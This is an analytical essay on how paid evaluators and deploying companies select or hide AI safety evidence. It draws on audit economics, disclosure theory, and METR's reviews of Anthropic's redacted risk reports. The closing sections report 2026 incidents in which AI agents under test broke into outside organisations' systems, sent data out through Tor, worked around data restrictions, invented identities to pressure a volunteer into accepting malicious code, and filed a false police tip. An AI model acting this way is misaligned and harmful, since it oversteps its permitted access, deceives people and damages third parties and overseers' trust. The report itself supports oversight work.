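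### Raters whom issuers pay

A credit rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Until the early 1970s, investors paid for the ratings. In 1970 Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, but Standard & Poor's didn't start charging issuers of corporate bonds until 1974. For a few years, the two agencies rated the same bonds under different payment systems.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) uses this gap to study 797 corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than Standard & Poor's. Once Standard & Poor's charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The rise was mainly in bonds where it could expect larger fees or where the borrower's credit was weaker. This is the pattern one would expect if β had increased, though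 the study was not a randomised experiment. Both agencies had valuable reputations with investors throughout.

*Rating the Raters* (2009), by Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, asks when reputation is enough to discipline an agency like this. Some agencies in their model always tell the truth, while an opportunistic one weighs the fee for a generous rating against the income it would lose if investors stopped believing it. Investors can't tell the two apart until a highly rated product fails. Reputation keeps the opportunistic agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than rating complex products. If complex products are its main business, it sometimes inflates its ratings once its reputation is good enough, and always does so at a still higher reputation, until failures destroy investors' confidence.

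The result matches the earlier finding that biased evaluators lie most when the regulator already trusts them. It also implies that income from elsewhere acts as a kind of bond, since an agency caught lying about one product can lose its other business too. By that standard METR is fairly well placed, because its donors presumably pay for rigour and could leave if they stopped believing its work was rigorous. Even if its staff are sincere, a young company has no such bond when its revenue comes mostly from testing three or four developers' models.

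Competition among evaluators may not help either. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third agency, Fitch. As Fitch's market share rose, the two established agencies issued higher ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. If issuers choose who rates them, new competitors give them more opportunity to look for a lenient rater. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) presents a theoretical model of the same danger, in which an issuer can collect several opinions and buy the most favorable one. An AI developer could similarly hire several red teams and give the next contract to the most lenient.

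Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet suggested taking the choice of rating agency away from the issuer. The issuer would instead pay a central platform, which would choose and pay the agency. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain complex products, but the final Dodd–Frank Act only required a study. The securities regulator published it in 2012 and did not set up a board. Factories in western India provide better evidence on how assignment works in practice.

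### The pollution audits in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires plants with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. Ordinarily, each plant chose and paid its auditor, and the report went to the state's pollution control board. The board could remove dishonest auditors from the scheme, so auditors had reason to protect their reputation with the regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested an alternative in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the board, they divided 473 plants at random into two groups and followed them for two years. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their auditors. In the treatment group, the researchers changed several things together:

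- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central pool paid every auditor the same fixed fee, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit.
- Independent technical teams returned to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

The researchers also took repeat measurements at control plants to see how bad the ordinary system was. Auditors under that system reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Suspiciously many audit readings fell just below the legal limit, as one would expect if auditors wrote down whatever the client needed.

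Auditors in the reformed system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group. Most of the reduction came from the plants that had polluted most, which had the most to fear from the board once it received accurate figures.

### Which part of the reform did the work

The changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't give a separate figure for each. But some auditors worked for plants in both groups, and they reported more truthfully under the reformed rules than under the ordinary ones. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. It also didn't depend on auditors' general concern for their reputation with the board, since each auditor had the same reputation whichever kind of plant they were auditing.

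The two-reputation payoff suggests how the parts fit together. Random assignment and the central pool stopped the plant from rewarding a friendly auditor or dismissing a strict one. That removed most of β, but gave the auditor no reason to do the job well. An auditor with a guaranteed fee could save money by staying at home and inventing a plausible reading. Repeat measurements created a risk that the invention would be caught, and accuracy payments meant that the auditor earned less if the reading was wrong.

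Repeat measurements alone might also have helped, but the auditor would still have needed the plant for next year's work. The board would have had to make the penalty for a false reading larger than the value of the client, and its existing power to remove auditors had not made them honest. Most likely, independence from the client was necessary, and checking made the independent auditors accurate. The fixed fee from the pool probably mattered less than the plant's loss of the right to choose its auditor. A plant that can choose has influence even if the money passes through a pool, and without that choice it has little to gain by paying the auditor well.

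### Assigning evaluators when there are few of them

Pooled payment would be the easiest part to copy for AI. A regulator or an industry body could charge developers a levy and pay evaluators from it. Brundage and colleagues list this option alongside payment by insurers and by large business users. They warn of "rubber stamping" when auditors compete for contracts from the companies they audit, but they don't recommend any one arrangement because there is so little evidence. Several METR staff are among the paper's authors. A levy would help most with commercial evaluators such as Accenture, which Anthropic named as one of its evaluators in October. It would do little for METR, which already takes no company money, unless the levy also covered computing and model use.

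Random assignment is harder because it requires several qualified evaluators to choose from. At the beginning of 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that the organisations testing the most capable models together had only a few hundred full-time staff doing that work, with 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. These groups also specialise, Apollo in deception, SecureBio in biological risks and Transluce in methods that look inside the model. If only two groups can test competently for deception, choosing between them at random hardly changes which evaluators a developer deals with. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models allows for this shortage by requiring signatories to obtain outside evaluations only if they can find qualified assessors. Licensing evaluators could shrink the pool further at first.

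Even with a large pool of evaluators, the developer would have more influence than a factory in Gujarat had. An auditor there needed to put an instrument in a chimney, and another team could repeat the reading a few days later. An AI evaluator needs logs, unreleased models and staff willing to explain them. A developer that can't choose its evaluator can still answer the evaluator's questions slowly or send a junior employee to meetings. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A team that works in the company's offices on its laptops can meet the financial condition much more easily than the operational one.

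Repeat checks should carry over better because they don't require a second METR. A government institute with its own access could rerun a random tenth of METR's tests, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported more than 100 technical staff. The checking team would need the same version of the model and the same settings, which the developer would have to keep available after the first tests. Repeat checks would catch an evaluator that reported a result it hadn't obtained. They would be less effective against the softening METR described, where the test results may be accurate but the evaluator chooses which claims to include.

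Longer contracts may be an easier way to reduce β, which is the product of V and d. V will stay high as long as developers control access that evaluators can't get elsewhere, but d depends on how easily a developer can end the relationship in response to a bad report. A three-year agreement that fixed access terms at the start and gave the developer no right to leave early would bring d close to zero for most of that time, without requiring any new evaluators. The pressure would return as renewal approached. A regulator could then decide whether to renew the contract, which is a smaller step than choosing every evaluator, or require a change of evaluator if the field had grown enough to supply another one.

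## What a deployer can leave out of checkable evidence

In Li's model, every report is cheap talk, so a biased deployer can turn a bad result into a clean one by changing a word. Much of what a red team hands over is harder to alter. In the office assistant example, the transcripts of the 32 successful attacks record every prompt and reply, and anyone with the same version of the AI model could rerun the attacks. The company could leave these transcripts out much more easily than it could forge 40 clean ones, which would require several of its engineers to keep the secret.

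Checkable evidence matters mainly for clean results. In Li's basic model nobody invents bad results, so the regulator already believes any she receives. But if she accepts a clean result only when the logs come with it, a deployer with a bad result can no longer report a clean one. It can still send only part of the evidence, or send nothing and let her think there was no test. How much it gains depends on what she infers from the missing evidence.

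### Why silence should count as bad news

Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both from 1981, conclude that a buyer should assume the worst about anything a seller withholds, and that a seller who expects this will withhold nothing.

Suppose a test gives the filter a score from 0 to 100, with every score equally likely, and the regulator is as permissive as the score she expects. If all deployers kept their scores to themselves, she would expect 50. Any deployer with a higher score would then show it. Silence would now mean a score between 0 and 50, or 25 on average, so deployers with scores of 30 or 40 would show theirs too. That lowers her estimate for the silent ones to 12.5, and so on down. In the end only a deployer with a score of 0 has nothing to gain by speaking. Economists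 call this unraveling. It needs no legal duty and no concern for reputation, but it does need five premises:

- The regulator knows that the deployer has a score.
- The deployer can hide the score but can't fake it.
- Showing the score costs the deployer nothing.
- She knows which way the deployer leans. If some companies wanted heavy restrictions, perhaps to hold back smaller rivals, a missing score might be a good one.
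- She draws the inference and can act on it. In a laboratory experiment, *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found that people were too trusting when the other side stayed silent, and that those with poor scores took advantage. A regulator has more practice, but the law may not let her treat a missing page as a failed test.

The same reasoning applies to an incomplete report. If the regulator knows that the red team tried 15 classes of attack and the file covers 14, she should assume that all 40 attempts in the missing class succeeded. Only 32 did, so the company would do slightly better by including that class.

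### When the regulator doesn't know whether there was a test

Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) drops the first premise by assuming that investors can't tell whether a manager is hiding information or has none. A manager with bad news can therefore pass for one with no news.

With the scores above, let q be the probability that the deployer has a test result, and suppose that a deployer without one can't prove it. If q is one half, then among 200 deployers 100 have no result, and their filters would score 50 on average. Of the other 100, about 41 have scores below 41 and say nothing. The silent group as a whole averages 41, so a deployer with a score of 30 gains by joining it, while one with a score of 45 does better to speak. In general, deployers hide every score below

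100 × √(1 − q)/(1 + √(1 − q)).

Even when the regulator is 99 per cent sure that a test took place, the deployer still hides the worst 9 per cent of results, which are the ones the regulator most needs.

Reputation reduces the hiding. In the earlier worked case of a single party reporting directly (θ = 0.5, p = 0.9, α = 1), suppose that the party must now either show its result or claim to have none. Its gain in permissiveness from hiding a bad result is

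(1 − q)(2p − 1)/(2(1 − q) + q(1 − n)),

which is zero when the regulator is certain that a test took place. As before, the party also expects to lose reputation by hiding the result, and a biased party shows just enough of its bad results to make the gain and the loss equal. The table gives the answers for both models.

| Probability that a result exists (q) | Without reputation: scores hidden | With reputation: share of bad results a biased party shows |
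|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 |
| 0.99 | Below 9 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | Below 24 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | Below 33 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | Below 41 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | Below 49 | 0.15 |

When these reports were cheap talk and the regulator knew about the test, a biased party reported 32 per cent of its bad results. Checkable evidence does much better if the regulator is fairly sure that a test took place. If she thinks it about as likely as not, the improvement nearly disappears, because saying "we didn't test for that" works almost as well as falsely reporting a pass. A regulator who can't make companies disclose their results could still gain a lot from a reliable list of the tests they have run.

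A company can also avoid creating a result by refusing a test. According to Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute that September. The refusal became public, so readers, unlike investors in Dye's model, could draw conclusions from it. But a company may have several reasons to refuse a test, and a refused test leaves no transcript for anyone to demand later.

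### Honest parties who hold back true facts

Morris's collapse of honest advice depended partly on advisers being unable to prove what they knew. Orzach (2025), in *Self-Censorship of Hard Information*, shows that checkable evidence may not prevent the collapse, even though a transcript is equally good evidence whoever produces it. In Orzach's model, the adviser can withhold a fact but can't invent one. He may be biased, or he may want exactly what the decision maker wants, and either way he cares about looking unbiased. The decision maker believes the fact he reports, but she also considers whether a biased adviser would have been more likely to look for it.

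Suppose a regulator thinks a red team is as likely to be alarmist as objective. Alarmist teams search harder for danger and find proof of a serious flaw in six projects out of ten, while objective teams find it in three. If every team shows what it finds, showing proof lowers her probability that the team is objective from 50 to 33 per cent, and showing nothing raises it to 64 per cent. A team of either type that cares enough about her opinion will therefore withhold its proof.

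In Orzach's simplest example, the regulator, the objective team and the alarmist team all want restrictions if the model is dangerous. Yet for some values of the two search rates, once the weight on reputation is high enough, neither team discloses the danger and the regulator leaves the model unrestricted.

Orzach proves that the decision maker learns everything only if unbiased advisers are more likely than biased ones to have information and both care enough about reputation. Silence then suggests bias, so advisers report what they have. That may describe AI companies reasonably well, if the ones that take safety seriously also run more tests. And when the regulator suspects companies of favouring approval, an honest company has no reason to fear that reporting a bad finding will make it look biased. Self-censorship is more of a danger one step earlier, among evaluators whom officials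 suspect of wanting to slow AI down.

Orzach's remedy is for the adviser to commit to a disclosure policy before seeing any results. If reputation matters enough, both kinds of adviser then promise to reveal everything, because the decision maker would take any other promise as a sign of bias. Disclosing a damaging result then no longer affects the adviser's reputation. But advisers can rarely bind themselves, so somebody else has to hold the plan, require every result it covers and refuse any others. A regulator or standards body could do much of this if it held the test plans that Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to record in advance.

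The remedy suits red-teaming less well than clinical trials or field experiments, because the best attacks are often unplanned. If the red team thought halfway through the job of splitting its request across documents, a rule against unplanned results would exclude the most important finding. A workable version would require the team to report every planned result and allow it to add others, though this would bring back some suspicion about why it added them.

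### New York City's missing audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires some employers to publish audit results, but outsiders don't know which employers have something to publish. The law, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor check it every year for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the software.

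In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and notices to candidates. They found 18 reports and 13 notices.

The students could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law. The law applies only where software substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the software's output must be the only factor, outweigh every other factor or override a human decision. An employer whose recruiters read each score alongside a CV can decide that the law doesn't cover it, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. A missing audit might therefore mean that an employer uses no such software, that it considers its software exempt, or that it is ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance".

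This is Dye's problem in an extreme form. If only one employer in ten had an audit to show, silence would hurt an employer so little that, on the scale used above, almost every employer with a below-average result would withhold it. The posted audits look consistent with that, since nearly all reported ratios above 0.8. The ratio is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most favoured group, and American employment lawyers commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. But employers might also have dropped tools that did badly, or most of the tools might have been fair. Without a count of all completed audits, nobody can say how much of the good record comes from employers withholding bad results.

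An audit of the law's enforcement, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, suggests that the city could have found out more. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. The department had relied largely on complaints and had received only two in about two years. A rejected applicant is unlikely to complain about a missing audit if she doesn't know that software ranked her.

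A regulator of advanced AI starts from a better position because only a few companies build the most capable models, they announce their releases, and she can safely assume that they test them. But she is much less likely to know which tests they ran, how many versions of each they tried, and which results they didn't publish.

### What Anthropic has left out of its risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports, and METR's reviews of them, give the best public record of how a deployer selects evidence. In October 2025, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their users or developer. Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the version it planned to publish, and asked METR to comment in public on the differences. METR considered four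 things:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons
- whether the redactions struck a reasonable balance between the company's interests and the public's
- whether any of them affected METR's disagreements with the report

The redactions were fairly small. They covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how far its internal research had progressed. Anthropic cited the risk of misuse and commercial sensitivity, and METR agreed that these reasons applied to the material. METR also judged the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked every one.

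METR also got some redacted information restored. It had relied on evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and it recommended that Anthropic summarise that evidence for readers. The final report disclosed that Anthropic had given METR an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4, but left out the estimate itself. METR considered these the only redactions that mattered to its assessment.

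Unmarked omissions are harder to judge than redactions, which at least show readers where something was removed. A summary with no redactions can hide more and attract less attention. In its updated review of a section of Anthropic's February 2026 report, METR found no specific redactions that Anthropic wanted comment on. But the report relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a staff survey, and gave readers only a summary of the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the underlying evidence was appropriate.

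Careful wording can also leave out information, as it did in the August 2026 report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its private central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

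The public sentence was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. A reader might reasonably have pictured an estimate of 1.3. Checking logs or transcripts could not have revealed the omission, because nothing in the sentence was clearly false. METR could point it out because it had both versions, and readers didn't learn of it until November.

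METR's assessment of Anthropic's research that month concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI itself probably caused most of the speed-up. Anthropic had given METR training metrics, computing budgets, scores for unreleased models, forecasts and interviews with staff. It then removed most of the evidence that had influenced METR most. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that the missing parts included the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which bears directly on whether the acceleration will continue. He took the published figures to be only the part of the case that METR was free to make, and thought the full case was stronger.

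His reading is plausible but not certain. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. An outside expert with the full file might have reached a higher or lower figure than METR's.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted removed, but METR said it had described all the ones that mattered to its conclusions. Readers now have a rough list of the missing evidence, which they didn't have for the February report.

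### The terms for embedded evaluators

METR could describe the gaps because it had negotiated the right to do so. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cited two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. A month earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence".

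According to Reuters, the companies feared that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Another person, who knew about earlier dealings, said the arguments are hard to settle because the information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk can be what a company regards as its most valuable secrets.

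Two days later Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR. Anthropic gave up any veto over the embedded team's reports, limited its redactions to narrow, agreed categories and let METR say whether those redactions were justified. The November assessment was subject to broader redaction rights, which covered any non-public information.

The narrower categories might not have made much difference to that report, because even a narrow category can cover most of the evidence on a particular question. In its October announcement, Anthropic gave computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive. METR had examined both, among other things, to find out how fast the company was moving.

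OpenAI announced its terms for embedded assessments on November 16. They include procedures for resolving disputes, a secure on-site environment, cooling-off periods and a waiting period before publication, and they vary by evaluator. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them, and can list the questions it could not assess. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential to the pilot.

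Goodfire, another of the four assessors, has a different arrangement. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's assessments, and Goodfire will publish what it learns as the work goes on. If Goodfire didn't mention a problem, outsiders would find it very hard to tell what that meant.

Apollo's terms also restrict what it can use from conversations. If an engineer mentions informally that a safeguard often fails, Apollo can't publish that unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but it probably also keeps out some true ones. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits the conclusions. A public refusal to confirm a specific statement is close to the situation Grossman and Milgrom considered, because everyone knows the company was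 asked and could have answered.

On paper, Anthropic's arrangement gives the evaluator more freedom to criticise a redaction, while Apollo's terms are more explicit about bad findings and interviews. Neither gives the evaluator the final decision on what counts as confidential.

### Does a visible redaction make companies disclose more?

An evaluator's right to reveal redactions restores the first premise of unraveling, that readers know the evidence exists. Dye's manager can then no longer pretend to have none. In its report on four AI companies, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the text said so. If readers trust METR to flag every important redaction, an unmarked passage reassures them that nothing important is missing, and a company can't remove a damaging result unnoticed.

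But the third premise, that disclosure costs nothing, still fails. Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that some bad news stays hidden even when readers know what disclosure costs. On the scale from 0 to 100, suppose that publishing a result costs a company the equivalent of 10 points because rivals learn from it. A company with a score of 20 then gains nothing by publishing, because it would be left with 10 points, and readers already value a silent company at 10, the average of scores from 0 to 20. All scores below 20 stay hidden, including those between 10 and 20 that are better than this average, so readers who assume that a silent company scored 0 are usually wrong.

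In practice, outsiders also don't know how much publishing a result would harm the company. Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the material really would help rivals, the company would remove it whether it looked good or bad, and readers could infer almost nothing about the result from the redaction. Doubt about the reason for a redaction then has the same effect as doubt about the test in Dye's model. If a quarter of the results are real trade secrets that the company would never publish, it can hide the worst third of the others among them.

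Anthropic's reason has some force. An account of how a leading company doubled its rate of progress might help others do the same, and a reader worried about the pace of AI might prefer it to stay secret. But we would also expect a company protecting its lead to give this reason, and nothing in the public record distinguishes the two motives. Cotra points out that companies learn about one another's safety practices mostly from published work, because legal and social obstacles make it hard for competitors to share them privately. If companies publish less about training and monitoring, their rivals may also be slower to copy what makes models safer.

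An evaluator could resolve much of the doubt by separating necessary redactions from convenient ones, as METR did in October 2025. If METR announced that a redaction mattered to its conclusions and that no real secret required it, readers could go back to assuming the worst. But they would be relying on METR's judgement about evidence they couldn't see, so instead of checkable evidence they would have an uncheckable claim from a party that depends on the company for access. METR would also find it harder to judge redactions of research methods than of, say, instructions for a weapon.

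The November case differs helpfully from the theory because Anthropic removed the evidence but left METR's conclusion. Readers learned the bad news but couldn't check it. That matters little to a regulator who trusts METR, but a good deal more to one who doesn't, or who has to defend her decision in court against a company with the full data. Visible redactions therefore protect an evaluator's conclusion from being removed but do little to make companies publish the evidence behind it.

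### Confidential disclosure to a public body

Most of the companies' reasons for withholding evidence are objections to publishing it. A rival can't learn from a document that only a regulator reads, unless it leaks. A company that refuses even confidential disclosure has a weaker excuse, so a regulator has more reason to take the refusal as a sign of bad results.

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask for the full version of METR's November report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on December 4, broadly agreeing with METR's conclusions but refusing to provide either the unredacted report or the missing information. White repeated that the material was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White also accepted that withholding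 it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing sensitive material but argued that Anthropic could still give it to the committee in confidence, and he asked for a confidential copy by December 11. He added that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

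Byrne drew a conclusion about the company's motives, which is closer to reputation in Li's sense than to unraveling. He didn't suggest that the missing pages showed a greater danger than METR had reported. Since METR had already published its main conclusions about risk, the committee probably expected the missing pages to contain more detail rather than a hidden catastrophe. Anthropic seems to have lost some trust by refusing, without anyone's estimate of the risk changing very much.

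The committee scrutinises government policy and can't order changes to a model, so its experience is only a partial guide to how a regulator would fare. Anthropic might also worry more about leaks from a group of politicians than from a technical agency with secure systems. An agency could reduce that worry by sending a few cleared specialists to read the evidence at the company's offices, much as METR's staff do. The specialists could use METR's table of withheld evidence to work out what to ask for. The agency's legal powers would determine whether the company had to show it to them.

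## Whether the regulator ever learns the truth

After a release, a regulator can compare what happens with the evidence she received beforehand. In Li's model, she always learns whether the AI model was safe, and much of reputation's effect depends on this. But some AI risks may never become visible, and a company may know about a failure long before the regulator does. Li's formulas also let us calculate what reputation achieves if the regulator never learns the truth.

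### Reputation without later evidence

If the regulator never learns the truth, the gain from hiding a bad finding is still (2p − 1)/(2 − N), because she acts before she could have learned it anyway. A bad finding that reaches her still raises each party's reputation to θ/n. Only the reputation after a clean report changes, because she can no longer check the report against what happened.

Half of all tests come out bad, so a clean report arrives with probability 1 − N/2. If a particular party is objective, only the other links could have stopped a bad finding, and the probability is 1 − N/(2n). After a clean report, that party's reputation is therefore θ(2 − N/n)/(2 − N). Subtracting this from θ/n and multiplying by α gives the cost of hiding a bad finding:

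αθ(1 − n)/n × 2/(2 − N).

The gain and the cost now both contain 1/(2 − N), which cancels when they are equal. What remains is

n = αθ/(αθ + (2p − 1)/2),

unless that is below θ, in which case biased parties hide everything and n equals θ. The length of the chain has dropped out. In the worked case (θ = 0.5, p = 0.9, α = 1), n is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a biased party passes on 11 per cent of bad findings in any chain.

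| Number of links | Share a biased party passes on: truth comes out | Truth never comes out | Probability that a bad finding reaches the regulator: truth comes out | Truth never comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

Hiding a bad finding raises permissiveness by as much as it lowers the party's reputation, as it should. With one link, permissiveness rises by 0.55, and the party's reputation is 0.35 instead of 0.90, also a difference of 0.55. With two links, both amounts are 0.47.

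Reputation still has some effect because the regulator gives a party credit for delivering bad news, even without knowing whether the news was right. This credit also kept biased parties partly honest in a very long chain, which is why the pass-on rate is 0.56 in both cases.

But the parties no longer affect one another's honesty. Blame sharing outweighed credibility reduction only because the regulator knew more when she judged the parties than when she acted. Now she knows the same at both times, so the two effects cancel exactly. If she raises the deployer's weight on reputation from 1 to 5, a biased deployer passes on 72 per cent of bad findings, but a biased evaluator still reports only 11 per cent. The probability that a finding reaches her rises from 0.31 to 0.48. It would be 0.57 if the truth came out.

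Bad results go unreported more often when the regulator never learns the truth, and the drop in reporting is largest when tests are accurate. With a perfect test and direct reporting, a biased evaluator reports a third of its bad results if the regulator eventually learns the truth and none if it doesn't. When the test is right only six times in ten, whether the regulator learns the truth makes almost no difference to reporting.

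In practice, an unsafe model might fail visibly some of the time. If half of unsafe models fail visibly and no safe models do, a biased evaluator reports 19 per cent of its bad results when it reports directly to the regulator, and 14 per cent when it reports through a deployer. If only one unsafe model in ten fails visibly, both figures are about 12 per cent, barely higher than if none did.

Even the reputation a party gains by reporting bad news depends on the regulator knowing the direction of its likely bias. If she thinks a biased evaluator is as likely to be alarmist as to favour approval, a bad report is no more a sign of objectivity than a clean one. Without later evidence, lying then doesn't harm an evaluator's reputation, so biased evaluators of both kinds always send the report that fits their bias.

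### Which findings events put to the test

The filter in the office assistant example is among the easiest AI safeguards to test, because thousands of people will use the assistant, some will try to misuse it, and the split-request attack works four times in five. The company will probably see successful attacks in its logs within weeks. The regulator may take longer to find out, since an intruder who got help from the assistant has no reason to explain how.

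The regulator can hardly tell from events whether an estimate of a small risk of catastrophe was right. According to the news site SOFX, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic sabotage involving Claude Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", relying heavily on the model's similarity to earlier ones that people had used widely without warning signs. Suppose one evaluator puts such a risk at 1 per cent a year and another at 0.1 per cent, and the regulator considers the two figures equally likely to be right. After ten years without a catastrophe, she should still put only 52 per cent on the lower figure. The model will have been retired long before then, and the evaluator may have closed.

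Failures short of catastrophe can test part of such a claim. If a model attacks a real company during an exercise, the attack shows how the model behaves when a task goes wrong. Anthropic wrote in its September assessment of four such incidents that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences of known alignment problems could be.

An honest warning can look false if the company fixes the fault before release. The red team reports the split-request attack, the company repairs the filter, and nothing happens. In Li's main model this doesn't harm the red team, because nobody in that model invents bad results. But it can hurt a red team that the regulator suspects of being alarmist. In the earlier example, her probability that such a team was objective fell only from 0.50 to 0.47 after a report of bad results that proved right. If the model seems safe, it falls to 0.09 when she doesn't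 know about the repair, but only to 0.33 when she does, because the lack of incidents is then no evidence about the original filter.

So the most useful warnings can do the most harm to the red team that gives them. A company could prevent this by keeping the unrepaired version and letting someone run the same attack on it and on the repaired one. But it has little reason to do so unless it cares about the red team's standing with the regulator.

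### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. The security firm Irregular had built the test environments. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online.

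The earliest of these incidents dated from April. Nobody noticed them until after OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its test records. It went through 141,006 runs and had identified all three incidents by July 24. On July 27 it told Irregular and tried to contact the affected organisations. It reached two, and neither had detected the intrusion. Anthropic published its account on July 30.

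That first search missed some records. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR's investigation, Anthropic found a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked a real target in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, flagging 9.2 million for closer reading, and found nothing else as bad. It disclosed the fourth incident on September 9, about eight months after the attack.

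The UK's AI Security Institute found its own incident much faster. According to its *Incident Report*, the unauthorised behaviour began on July 25, and on July 28 security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff stopped the tests within an hour. They found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. The institute told GitHub, the platform where the behaviour took place, before publishing the report on August 4.

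The speed was partly luck. The institute had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and an agent that hadn't used Tor might have gone unnoticed for longer.

Anthropic found further cases itself and described them on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had submitted sensitive forms on real websites, run commands on a server through a software flaw, and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency, but did not name the organisations publicly, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

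One of the organisations, Anthropic, identified itself. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out sample tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police site. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found the tip in their records, marked as spam.

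| Incident | When it happened | Who found it, and when | When outsiders heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 attacks a real target | January | Anthropic, August | Public, September 9 |
| Three break-ins during tests built by Irregular | From April | Anthropic, July 23–24 | Irregular and affected organisations, from July 27; public, July 30 |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July 18 | Anthropic | Police, October 7; public, October 9 |
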